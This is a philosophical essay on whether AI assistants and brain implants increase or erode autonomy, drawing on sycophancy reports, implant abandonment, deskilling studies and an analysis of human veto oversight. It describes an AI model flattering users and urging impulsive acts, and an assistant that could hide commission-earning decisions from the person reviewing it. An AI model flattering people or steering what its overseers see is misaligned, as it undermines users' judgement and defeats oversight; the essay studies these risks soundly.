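In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT and began to reverse the change three days later. OpenAI said in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model flatter people, validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Someone who acted on such encouragement may have lost autonomy, according to theories that consider how a person came by her attitudes, because the encouragement may have bypassed her judgement.

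Retuning can also help. Suppose the company learns that its assistant undervalues family and corrects this. Ana and the assistant may then respond better to her reasons, which is an improvement by the responsiveness test. The change is a loss only under theories about power, because the company has decided for her what counts as an improvement. The company could avoid most of this loss by telling her about the change and letting her keep the old weights.

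*Ranking for profit.* With equal weights, Ana's present job scored 6.5 and the post abroad 6. If a relocation firm paid the AI company a commission for each move, the company could reverse the order by secretly adding just over half a point to the post abroad. The ranking would then be based partly on the company's reasons, while Ana took it for advice based on hers. According to nearly every theory that takes into account how she decided, she would lose some autonomy by relying on it.

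An advertisement that a person can recognise is less worrying. In *Our Approach to Advertising and Expanding Access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced a test of labelled advertisements for American users of its free service and its cheapest subscription. It promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would not sell people's data to advertisers. Anthropic said in *Claude Is a Space to Think* (2026) that its assistant would carry no advertisements, and that the company would explain why if it reconsidered. If the companies keep these promises, theories about how people decide give no grounds for objection. Each company could still change its policy, so some domination remains, though a public promise makes a secret change riskier.

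*Raising the price.* Ana can weigh an openly stated price rise like any other reason, so it does not by itself interfere with how she decides. The company's power comes from her dependence on the assistant. Suppose moving to an equally good rival would take 40 hours of explaining her life again, and she values her time at €25 an hour. Over three years abroad, the company could charge her almost €28 a month more than the rival before she would be better off switching. Oshana and Pettit have some reason to object even if the company charges a fair price. But a tenant with a fair landlord is in much the same position, and we don't usually doubt that his decisions are his own. The loss of autonomy becomes serious only if Ana can no longer manage her life without the assistant.

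When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that suddenly withdrawing models that people depended on had been a mistake. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

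In *"Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts about the first withdrawal. Some people had built the model into their work, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that losing the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about rights. This is what Pettit's theory would predict, although people who post protests may not be typical users.

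The causal form of relational autonomy explains a different part of the loss. In the ten versions of the job offer, Ana recognised nine decisive reasons with the assistant but only four without it. If the company withdrew the assistant, she would be less able to respond to reasons until she found a replacement or relearned the skill. This loss doesn't occur if the company keeps the product running. Withdrawing an assistant doesn't always make people less autonomous, though. OpenAI had made GPT-4o too flattering a few months earlier, and someone may miss an assistant that was bad for her judgement.

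*The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* quotes a definition of mental privacy as protection against others intruding on a person's mental information without consent. The definition covers information that others infer from indirect evidence as well as from the brain, so it could include what they infer about Ana's guilt from her mail. Telakivi and colleagues warn that third parties may control cognitive aids and collect data through them, leaving users unable to control who has access to their mental lives. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements. For example, it said, someone who chats about hiking might then see advertisements for hiking boots.

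If a company reads Ana's messages and does nothing with them, her reasons and desires stay the same. But if she knows about it, she may decide worse, because she might stop mentioning her father's health and the assistant would then rank her options without that information. On Pettit's theory, the data matters mainly because it makes the company's other powers more effective. For example, if the company knows when Ana feels guilty, it can mention the field station then. If it keeps the data secure and never looks at it, the loss is small.

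A provider can also change a relationship without doing anything wrong. For *Living with Brain Data*, Zhu and Marathe interviewed 17 patients and caregivers about brain implants for epilepsy. The interviewees said that an engineer responsible for the device had joined their clinic visits, and that transferring data had become part of their lives.

### An implant removed after its maker failed

Rita Leggett developed severe epilepsy as a small child. She could not go to the supermarket by herself, the ethicist Frederic Gilbert says in the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. She then joined a trial of a seizure-warning implant made by the company NeuroVista. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she had never had a self she could trust until then, and she said of the device, "We became one."

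Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod hold that self-trust is necessary for autonomy, because people must rely on their own judgement to govern themselves by it. On that view, besides signalling when to take her medication, the implant gave Leggett a self-trust that she had lacked and that autonomy requires.

The company went bankrupt, and in 2013 Leggett's implant was removed against her wishes. For *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed a patient from this trial over six years. She reported being more capable of acting while she had the implant and suffering lasting trauma from its removal. They conclude that the removal deprived her of capacities she had newly acquired.

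*Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) explains why Leggett had little real choice. An implant needs new batteries, recalibration and software updates, so keeping it without support would have exposed her to harm. Sponsors have no legal duty to provide this support unless the trial agreement includes it, which it usually doesn't. International ethical guidelines call for continued access to beneficial treatments, but they did not secure it for her.

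Another participant in a NeuroVista trial, Hannah Galvin, had lost her hopes of a ballet career to epilepsy. Euronews (2023) reports that she came to see her implant as "a weird robot inside of me". The harm of removing a device therefore depends on what it has come to mean to the person.

Domination explains only part of what happened to Leggett. The people running a bankrupt company may want to maintain its implants but be unable to. Nobody is then exercising power over the patients, but they lose just as much. The causal account explains this better, because it covers whether the relationships that support someone's autonomy will last.

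Others have had losses like Leggett's. Neurotech Reports describes how Northstar Neuroscience closed in 2009 after a stroke trial failed. Surgeons then had to remove implants from several people in the company's depression trial, even though those people were getting good results.

In *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, Okun, Marjenin and colleagues define abandonment to include failing to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of a device's labelled lifetime. They do not count a failed trial as abandonment in itself, but they say researchers must warn participants beforehand that the trial could stop, tell them when it does and direct them to other treatments. They also describe "shelving", in which a company keeps an effective device off the market for commercial reasons, and note that this is legal.

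### The company as part of the agent

If a device can be part of someone's mind, its maker might be part of a larger agent. In *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, Cash (2010) sees a strong parallel between the extended-mind view and feminist criticism of the ideal of self-sufficiency, and applies the feminist view of autonomy to extended minds. Other people, tools and social norms can support or undermine a person's agency. Cash concludes that thinking and responsibility are fundamentally communal, and that individual thought and responsibility are special cases.

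*Socializing Responsibility* (2018) develops a similar idea using the case of Professor Plum, whom neuroscientists manipulate. Fischer asks whether Plum responds to reasons. The chapter proposes asking whether anything in the situation does, and suggests that Plum and the neuroscientists may together form an agent that responds to reasons, even if no individual member does. People could hold such an agent to account, as they do with nations and corporations, for instance by dissolving it.

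This approach is useful for deciding whom to blame. Ana's father can reasonably complain about the company even if nobody there understood what the update would do to her. The approach is less useful for deciding whether Ana governed her choice, because Ana, the assistant and the company may together respond very well to reasons that could be the company's. Cash allows that a person's surroundings can impair her autonomy as well as support it, so we still need a way to tell which has happened. One way is Westlund's test, which depends on whether Ana herself can answer for the decision.

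### People who choose dependence

A common objection to relational accounts is that they deny autonomy to too many people, including some who have chosen to depend on others. Oshana describes a woman under the Taliban who cannot support herself, travel alone or decide how her children are educated, and holds that she is not autonomous even if she endorses this life. Westlund thinks that a woman who freely accepts subordination can be autonomous if she is prepared to respond to critics, even when they fail to convince her. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* points out that Oshana and Westlund reach conflicting conclusions about the same example.

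Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that constitutive accounts cannot meet feminists' needs in an unjust world. One purpose of the concept of autonomy is to limit paternalism. If oppression by itself makes people non-autonomous, an official who wants to override an oppressed woman's choices can claim she has no autonomy to respect.

Users of AI could face the same problem. Bradford Smith, for instance, depends on his Neuralink implant and the chatbot Grok, both made by Elon Musk's companies. Doctors would insult and endanger him if they gave his wishes less weight because those companies could change or withdraw the products.

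Oshana could reply that Smith's choices may be locally autonomous even if the companies' power reduces his global autonomy. Doctors should then respect his choices, while regulators have a reason to restrain the companies. This is a good reply as long as people use the constitutive account to judge institutions and not to decide whose wishes count. It also fits the feminists' original point that everyone depends on other people. Dependence is objectionable when people lack protection against the person or company they depend on.

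The reply implies that if parliament restricted secret retuning tonight, Ana would wake up more autonomous, even if she hadn't heard about the law or changed in any way. That is odd if autonomy is a matter of how she decides, but it makes sense if autonomy includes her standing in relation to those with power over her. A slave would also gain something important if the law freed him while he slept.

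### Remedies

A duty of loyalty would require the provider to put Ana's interests first in the matters she entrusts to it. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed such a duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) for companies that people trust with their data. The duty would directly forbid ranking for profit, and it would reduce domination because the company could no longer ignore Ana's interests at will. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a similar proposal because directors already owe duties to shareholders. The objection is strongest for companies that earn money by influencing their users. A loyalty duty is also hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can inspect the weights, and it cannot keep a bankrupt company in business.

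Making it easier to leave would weaken several of the provider's powers. If Ana could transfer her history so that a rival needed only four hours of explanation, the extra price the company could charge her would fall from about €28 a month to less than €3. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives Europeans a limited right to move data they have provided to a company. European regulators interpret this to cover data that a service observes, but not what it infers. Ana could therefore take her messages but perhaps not what the assistant has inferred about her priorities, which may be the part she would most like to inspect. Being able to leave also does little to prevent secret changes, since she has no reason to leave over something she hasn't noticed, and it does little for someone who needs surgery to change provider.

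A model that ran on Ana's own computer would protect her better against overnight changes, because nobody else could retune or withdraw it. It could also keep her mail private. But she would have to maintain it herself, and she would still depend on whoever trained it, since she would inherit their judgements about what matters. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This commitment prevents some permanent losses, but it does not entitle users to keep using a model, and it may end if the company goes bankrupt, when it would be most needed.

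Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to a technique's effect as well as its purpose, so a company cannot always escape it by denying that it meant to manipulate anyone. But Ana might struggle to prove that a change in the weights was a manipulative technique, or that three years away from her father were a significant harm. The ban doesn't address price rises or withdrawal as such.

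Rules on neurotechnology mostly concern the brain. *Neurorights in the Constitution* describes the fear that others could use neural data outside medicine and science. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. A rule limited to neural data would protect a recording of Ana's brain activity but not her two years of mail, which may reveal more about what she wants.

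*Consent in flux* lists four proposed "neurorights": cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cassinadri and Ienca argue that the forced removal of Leggett's implant violated several of these, whether the implant was part of her mind or only supported it. Christoph Bublitz replies that existing rights can deal with many of the concerns behind such proposals. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* suggests that if the extended-mind view is correct, the established right to mental integrity could protect an implant directly. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep property rights over a device once it has become part of someone's body. Its proposed moratorium would prevent some people from becoming dependent on implants but wouldn't help those who already have them.

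New rights would be of limited use to a patient if the company that owed her support no longer existed. Someone like Leggett would be better protected if, before surgery, the sponsor set aside money for maintenance and the technical information another company would need to take over.

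## Whether AI can make a person more autonomous

A company has power over Ana partly because its assistant is so useful that she would lose a lot by giving it up. The assistant reads contracts she would never finish and finds jobs she would never hear about. This usefulness is also a reason to think that AI can make people more autonomous.

### The argument from competence and options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to form complex plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrates the need for options with two imagined people. A man who has fallen into a pit has enough food, but he can decide only such things as when to eat and sleep. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her. Both make choices all day, but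 neither has an adequate range of options, because his choices are all trivial and hers all concern survival.

The positive case for AI starts from the first two conditions:

1. A person becomes more autonomous if she gets better at choosing and planning, or gains a better range of options, as long as she stays independent.
2. AI can make people better at choosing and planning.
3. AI can give people a better range of options.
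4. Therefore AI can make people more autonomous, as long as they stay independent.

Casey Harrell clearly gained options from an implant that turns his attempts to speak into words. Ana's case is harder to judge, because she could already choose and plan for herself.

Philosophers have defended something like the second premise in the debate about drugs and genetic enhancement. In *Autonomy and Enhancement*, Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) reply to critics who think that enhancing children's abilities would violate their autonomy. They argue that some enhancements would increase it. Since philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, the paper focuses on reasoning, an ability that matters on most theories. Reasoning here includes drawing logical conclusions, understanding the relevant facts and assessing claims critically. On Frankfurt's theory, for example, an unwilling addict has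 to notice that her desires conflict before she can do anything about it. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu add that the standard examples of lost autonomy, such as brainwashing, manipulation, deception and lack of self-awareness, all interfere with reasoning.

Better reasoners may also be harder to influence. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because others in the room had given them. Schaefer and colleagues cite later studies in which more intelligent people conformed less, though they know of no similar studies of deception. They accept that someone who reasons too much may never decide, but they think good reasoning includes knowing when to stop. They also deny that their view justifies paternalism towards less intelligent people, because the right response to diminished autonomy is usually to help someone decide rather than to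 decide for her.

This defence applies only partly to AI, because it concerns abilities that a person has herself. Schaefer and colleagues say that people can better claim their ideas as their own when they engage with a problem directly instead of relying on others' perspectives. If the assistant points out that Ana has counted her moving costs twice, and she sees the mistake, it has improved her reasoning. If she adopts its conclusion because it sounds confident, as most of Shaw and Nave's participants did with wrong answers, she is more like the people in Asch's experiments who went along with the group.

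Much of what an assistant does is practical work, such as booking trains and filling in forms, rather than reasoning. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* quotes Niklas Juth's argument that enhancement can increase our capacity to put plans into effect. Schaefer and colleagues object that the main theories of autonomy do not require this capacity. They seem right that booking a train for Ana doesn't make her decision to travel any more her own, but she would have little reason to make plans if she could never carry them out.

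### Six imagined users

Telakivi and colleagues ask whether AI-extenders can change someone's status as a moral agent. They use three conditions: the person can choose freely, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. Three of their imagined users meet one of these conditions only because of a device.

- Mari has borderline personality disorder so severe that she cannot choose freely when her emotions run high. A shirt with built-in AI improves her impulse control, and she becomes able to.
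- Riku, who may be autistic, cannot read other people's emotions. He often fails to notice that he has upset someone, so he can't deliberate about what to do, although he would very much want to take their feelings into account. A helmet detects emotions in faces, movements and tones of voice, and he learns to use what it detects.
- Lisa is depressed. She knows what she ought to do and makes plans, but she can't get started. A "motivation pump" monitors her moods, recommends good times to act and releases chemicals that strengthen her motivation when she tries to carry out a decision.

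The other three meet all the conditions until they start using a device.

- Reko gets an assistant to manage his work, his children's hobbies and his messages to friends. It serves him well at first, but in time his choices come from the assistant and he no longer feels in charge of them.
- Jari buys a memory enhancer. It brings back long-lost scenes from his past, but it also supplies vivid scenes that never happened, and he begins to base moral decisions on them.
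- Sari has always been dutiful and is tired of the effort, so she hands morally demanding decisions to a "moral enhancer". She still does the right things, but the prompts don't feel like her own and she loses the motivation to act on them.

These changes are limited to particular domains. Riku was already responsible for keeping his promises, and the helmet makes him responsible for how he treats someone he has upset. The capacities also come in degrees, so a device may make one of them more reliable or extend it to more situations without taking anyone across a threshold.

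Some of these devices have real counterparts. Telakivi and colleagues cite a wristband, designed in 2010 for children with ADHD, that works with a heart-rate belt to detect an approaching outburst and suggest ways to calm down. The child still has to act on the suggestion, whereas Lisa's pump acts on her directly. Telakivi and colleagues think that motivation is probably harder to supply than impulse control or the recognition of emotions. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that techniques which change people's moral emotions without engaging their reasoning make them passive recipients, even if they consent. This objection applies only partly to Lisa, because she deliberates and decides before the pump does anything. It would apply more strongly if the pump also rewarded her for plans she had not made.

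The people who gain most from a device may be the least able to notice its mistakes. Ana can check a visa rule herself, but if Riku's helmet labels embarrassment as anger, he can't correct it by looking at the person's face, because he needs the helmet to read faces. He can ask people how they feel, or learn from a friend when the helmet tends to be wrong.

### Whether the asymmetry is principled

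Mari and Reko are each coupled with a device that affects one of their capacities. Yet it seems natural to say that Mari and her shirt together make up a moral agent, while Reko is a moral agent whose assistant gets in his way. Telakivi and colleagues defend this asymmetry. They argue that what makes up an agent is a separate question from what makes up a cognitive system. In their view, an agent is whatever has the capacities for agency, so anything that helps to provide those capacities is part of the agent, which includes Mari's shirt but not Reko's assistant.

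Whether a device counts as part of the agent depends on what it does to her agency, not on whether we approve of her conduct. Suppose Mari uses her new self-control to carry out a patient fraud that she would once have given away in an outburst. The result is bad, but the shirt still belongs to the agent because it provides a capacity for free choice. Sari's enhancer makes her behave well, but it still counts as an intruder because it weakens her motivation.

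The rule works less well for finding where the agent ends. Reko's assistant helped him in the spring and undermined him by the autumn. If the rule located the boundary, the app would have been part of him and then stopped being part of him, even though it was connected to him in the same way throughout. Jari's enhancer would be part of him when it produced a true memory, but not when it produced a false one a minute later. Nobody says this about ordinary memory, since if Jari misremembers a quarrel without any device, the mistake is his own.

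People do sometimes treat a condition inside the head as separate from the person. In another of the paper's examples, Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. His coach praises him for staying calm and blames the condition when he doesn't. The coach is being kind, and perhaps fair, but he is deciding what to blame Ilari for, not whether the condition is part of Ilari's mind.

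The asymmetry is therefore easier to defend as a rule about praise and blame. Even then, it could be too generous to users, who would take credit for a device's successes and disown its failures. Telakivi and colleagues limit this by making our judgement of Reko, Jari and Sari depend on whether they chose the device and knew the risks. For autonomy, we can avoid the question of boundaries by comparing each person with and without the device. With the device, Mari can govern more of her choices and Reko can govern fewer of his.

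### When more options help

An AI can easily lengthen a list of options without improving it. Raz thought that variety mattered more than number, since hundreds of identical houses offer hardly any choice compared with a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. Suppose Ana searches alone and finds the post abroad, her present job, a teaching job in her father's town and part-time work with the river authority. The assistant searches 200 openings and shows her the eight that best match her career so far, all of them research posts in distant cities. She has twice as many options, but they vary less, and all of them would take her away from her father.

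Nick Bostrom wrote that health, intelligence and self-control "tend to open more life paths than they block". *Brain stimulation for treatment and enhancement in children*, which quotes him, points out that such arguments assume an overall gain in options. Schaefer and colleagues argue that the main options a person loses by reasoning better, such as fitting into a manipulative community, are not worth having. This is plausible for reasoning, which is useful in almost any life. A filter, though, can remove excellent options as easily as bad ones. But Ana could also ask the assistant for the openings least like anything she has done before, and it might show her the teaching job and several others she would never have considered. The third premise is therefore true of only some filters.

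More options can also be a burden. Nobody could blame Ana for not applying for a job near her father if she had never heard of it, but once it is on her screen, he can ask why she didn't apply. Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion*, examines and rejects the objection that enhancement would make people worse off by giving them too much control, and with it an "explosion" of responsibilities. In any case, the objection is about well-being. Having more to answer for may make Ana less happy, but it reduces her autonomy only if she has so much to consider that she can no longer decide.

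### Skill with the device and without it

When the assistant is unavailable, Ana loses the competence she had only with its help. If she has stopped practising, she may also have lost some of the skill she had without it. Some of the best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In the three months before AI was introduced, the share was 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, it was 22.4%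 of 648 examinations without AI and 25.3% of 734 with it. AI therefore seemed to help compared with unaided work in the same months, but the doctors did no better with it than they had before they ever used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because they compared it with unaided work that had already got worse.

The study was observational, and the centres' workload changed along with their use of AI. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said the heavier workload might explain the decline. If it does, it presumably affected the days with AI too, in which case AI did raise detection by about three points. The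 centres with the best results beforehand also declined most, which could be partly chance, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through using AI.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens when the AI is taken away. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

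| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors clearly found more with AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The researchers had expected the improvement to last.

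The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. This would fit the explanation favoured by Budzyń and colleagues, that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Attention can recover in a way that forgotten knowledge does not. But three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and the group had about 17 months between the first and last phases, during which ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

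Other studies also suggest that less skilled users gain most. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports that trainees at one centre found adenomas in 51.5% of 33 examinations with AI and 27.2% of 81 without it, but the comparison was small and retrospective. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers 17,604 examinations, reports a much smaller overall difference, 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it.

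None of these studies measured autonomy, and finding a polyp is unlike deciding how much a promise matters. The studies support the claim that a person and an AI can be more competent together than the person alone, but they give little evidence that the person will stay more competent without the AI.

### Now, over a life, and without the device

Whether the assistant makes Ana more autonomous depends partly on what we mean by "autonomous." We could mean how well she governs her current choice with the assistant's help, how well she could govern that choice without it, or how much she directs her life over the years.

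Ana recognised nine of the ten decisive reasons to decline the post when she used the assistant, and four when she decided alone. Suppose that after relying on it for some years, she would recognise only three without it. She would then be more autonomous in assisted choices than she was before she had the assistant, but less autonomous in unassisted ones. By this count, almost any regular use is still worthwhile, because over many similar decisions she would recognise more than four reasons on average if she had the assistant for more than a sixth of them. At exactly a sixth, she would recognise nine reasons in one decision and three in each of the other five, which averages four.

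The count gives every decision equal weight, though some matter more than others. In Ana's second year abroad, a hospital might phone at night to ask whether her father should have a risky operation, and she would have to answer before she could consult anything. If she has let the assistant weigh her father's interests for years, she will need the skill she has used least. The Polish doctors also seemed to do worst without AI while they were still using it on other days. Someone who relies on an assistant most of the time may have the same problem whenever she has to manage without it.

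Ana could also make every choice well and still lose some control over the course of her life. An assistant that learns from her past choices may offer her a slightly narrower range of options each year. She might choose carefully among research posts for two decades without considering whether to leave research.

Krook expects such losses to become general even under a well-meaning AI, and compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who cannot manage them. An ordinary conservatorship begins after a person has become incapable, but in Krook's version people hand over their decisions while they can still make them and lose the ability afterwards. The Norwegian results are some evidence that this loss is not inevitable, though they concern a narrow skill over a period of months.

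Giving up a device does not always undo its effects. Telakivi and colleagues think that Reko, Jari and Sari would probably recover their lost capacities if they stopped using their devices, but warn that such devices can be addictive, that Reko may struggle to take charge again and that Jari may be stuck with his false memories. Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, list the "moral harms of disenhancement" among the problems that military use of AI may raise in more than ten years' time. Rita Leggett suffered a similar harm when she lost her implant.

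The objection that the benefit disappears with the device is weaker for people like Harrell. His implant did not take away an ability to speak, so without it he would be no worse off than his illness had already made him. Similarly, depending on glasses does not make a person less able to read. Ana did have an ability to lose, but she could keep it by letting the assistant read the small print, which she was never very good at, and continuing to weigh her career against her father herself. This would take her longer, and she would sometimes reach a worse decision than the assistant would have recommended.

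## Whether human control survives when most of the thinking is artificial

Ana can leave the small print to her assistant and still decide for herself how to weigh her career against her father. But if AI became far better than people at planning, it might do nearly all the thinking behind her decisions. Some technologists propose that people join their brains to AI to avoid being left behind.

### Merging with AI

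Elon Musk presents Neuralink's implants as a step in this direction. In *Elon Musk* (2019), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that people will not be able to outsmart a digital superintelligence, so they should join it. He says only that the chance of success is "above zero percent". The neuroscientist Christof Koch has similar hopes. Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* describes his call for a "crash program" in brain technologies.

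Part of Musk's argument is about speed. In a later interview (*Transcript for Elon Musk*, Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024), he estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. He says that dealing with a person would be like talking to a tree for an AI that could exchange a trillion bits per second. He thinks implants might make human output a thousand or a million times faster, which would help align AI with what people collectively want, though he does not call this a complete solution.

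By Musk's figures, the AI would still be about a million times faster than a person whose output had improved a millionfold. Faster communication also helps only if the AI is already disposed to do what people want. *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots*, a reply to Musk in The Conversation, points out that the communication works in both directions. An implant that let Ana tell her assistant more about her wishes could also give the assistant more influence over them.

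Musk uses an analogy to explain how such an unequal partnership could work. He describes the limbic system as the primitive part of the brain that produces impulses such as hunger and anger, and the cortex as the part that thinks and plans. The cortex is far more intelligent but works mostly to satisfy the limbic system, so "the dumb thing controls the smart thing". He thinks a superintelligence could form a third layer that outthinks the cortex and lives peacefully with both. People might then remain useful to AI as a "source of will". The argument has two premises:

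1. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, and yet it serves it.
2. An artificial layer would be related to the brain as the cortex is related to the limbic system.
3. Therefore an artificial layer could be much more intelligent than the brain and still serve it.

The claim that the cortex serves the limbic system is at best half true, since people also diet, keep tedious promises and get up when they are tired. In the 2024 interview, Musk describes making his engineers delete parts from a design despite their painful memories of needing a deleted part, and he calls this "a cortical override to a limbic instinct". Inverse's *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. superintelligence to the brain* summarises his view as saying that the cortex tries to control the limbic system. If an artificial layer followed the same pattern, it would sometimes override Ana.

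Serving Ana's limbic system would also be different from serving Ana. Musk suggests that a benign AI might just be trying to make the human limbic system happy. An AI could do that by soothing Ana's guilt whenever she thought of her father, but if she values her promise to him, she would rather keep it than stop feeling bad about breaking it. Musk accepts that people also have higher-level goals, such as understanding the universe. Once we include those, the limbic system is no longer the only source of will, and the analogy is much less simple.

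### Why the cortex is a poor model for AI

The analogy also assumes that an artificial layer would have the same reasons to cooperate as the cortex does. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together, and an animal whose planning led it to ignore hunger and danger would have left few descendants. AI has no such history, and the forum post *Alignment as Neural Integration* describes it as the inverse of a human. In this account, humans are limbic systems driving cortices, whereas an AI resembles a cortex that can imitate signs of feeling without feeling any urgency.

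A defender of merging can reply that training plays the same role as evolution, because developers keep the models that serve people well. But one of Musk's favourite examples counts against this reply. Evolution favoured sexual desire because it led to offspring, and people now put enormous effort into satisfying that desire without having children. So selecting for one result can produce a drive towards something else that used to accompany it. Similarly, a company that selects its assistant for high ratings from Ana may get one that pleases her rather than serves her.

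The cortex also shares the fate of the rest of the body. If Ana starves, so does her cortex, but her assistant runs on a company's servers and is unaffected if she spends three lonely years abroad. The company could tie its income to how well her life goes, though it would need a way to measure that. Even a shared fate doesn't guarantee that the cortex will serve the person's interests, since an addict's cortex may plan cleverly to get a drug that is killing both the addict and itself.

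Finally, nobody outside Ana designed her cortex or can update it overnight, but a company would make the implant and the AI connected to it. Musk sees merging as a protection against outside control. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes his hope for "a sort of democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations do not have a monopoly on it. Merging might give many more people access to artificial intelligence, but the company would still decide how it worked.

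The analogy is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligent layer would serve anyone, but it does make it plausible that something can direct a process without doing most of the thinking.

### Share of the thinking and role in control

A junior employee may spend a week comparing office buildings for a director who then picks one in a minute. The employee has done nearly all the thinking but has little control over the result. Similarly, if Ana sets her heating to 19 degrees in October, the thermostat switches the boiler on and off thousands of times before spring, but the temperature is still the one she chose.

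Suppose an AI assistant makes 1,000 small decisions a day for a woman, such as which messages to answer, which calls to put through and when to book a train home. How much control she has depends on her role in those decisions.

If she only sets goals, she might tell the assistant that she wants to do well at the institute and stay close to her father. These goals rule out some ways of running her life but leave the hardest question to the assistant. One assistant could pursue both goals by sending her home every fortnight, and another by sending her home twice a year with an expensive present.

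Standing policies give her more control. She might tell the assistant to put through every call from her father and never to let more than five weeks pass between visits. Policies like these settle many decisions without taking up her attention, and she can easily tell when the assistant has broken one. But she has to foresee what will matter. A rule about visits does not help if her father needs someone to read him his post every morning.

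With a veto, she can stop a decision, even one she did not foresee, but she cannot use it to start anything. If the assistant never proposes a visit to her father, she has nothing to refuse, and he remains alone.

If an AI assistant only consults a person, it asks what she thinks and then decides. She may have a lot of influence this way, as a child may when her parents ask where the family should live. But she has no authority, because the assistant decides how much her opinion counts. She could answer hundreds of questions a day, and so do more of the thinking than someone who sets one policy a year, and still have less control.

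### How much a veto can stop

People often propose a human veto as the safeguard when AI makes most of the decisions. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 decisions a day for Ana, 20 of them go against her values, and she recognises 40% of the bad decisions she sees. That 40% is about the rate at which people in Shaw and Nave's experiment rejected a chatbot's wrong answers when they had money at stake and immediate feedback.

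If she reviews 100 decisions at random, on average she will see 2 bad ones and stop 0.8 of them. The other 19.2 of the 20 bad decisions will go through. To stop 8, she would have to review all 1,000, which would take more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. But if the assistant picks out the 20 bad decisions and sends her only those, she can stop 8 in ten minutes.

| What Ana reviews | Bad decisions she sees | Bad decisions she stops | Time at 30 seconds each |
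|---|---|---|---|
| 100 decisions at random | 2 | 0.8 | 50 minutes |
| All 1,000 decisions | 20 | 8 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| The 20 bad ones, which the AI selects | 20 | 8 | 10 minutes |

The assistant's selection makes her veto ten times as effective as it would be with random review, but her control now depends on which decisions the assistant sends her. If it never sends the ones that earn its maker a commission, she will stop none of them, and she will have no sign of this because she will still be stopping several bad decisions every day.

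Random review is inefficient, but the assistant cannot steer it. Suppose one kind of bad decision occurs once a day. With 100 random reviews, Ana has a 4% chance of stopping it on any given day, and about a 71% chance of catching it at least once in 30 days. She could instead review the 20 decisions that the assistant sends and 80 of the others at random. If the assistant hid that kind of decision from her, she would still have about a 63% chance of catching it within 30 days, and once she did, she could make a policy against it.

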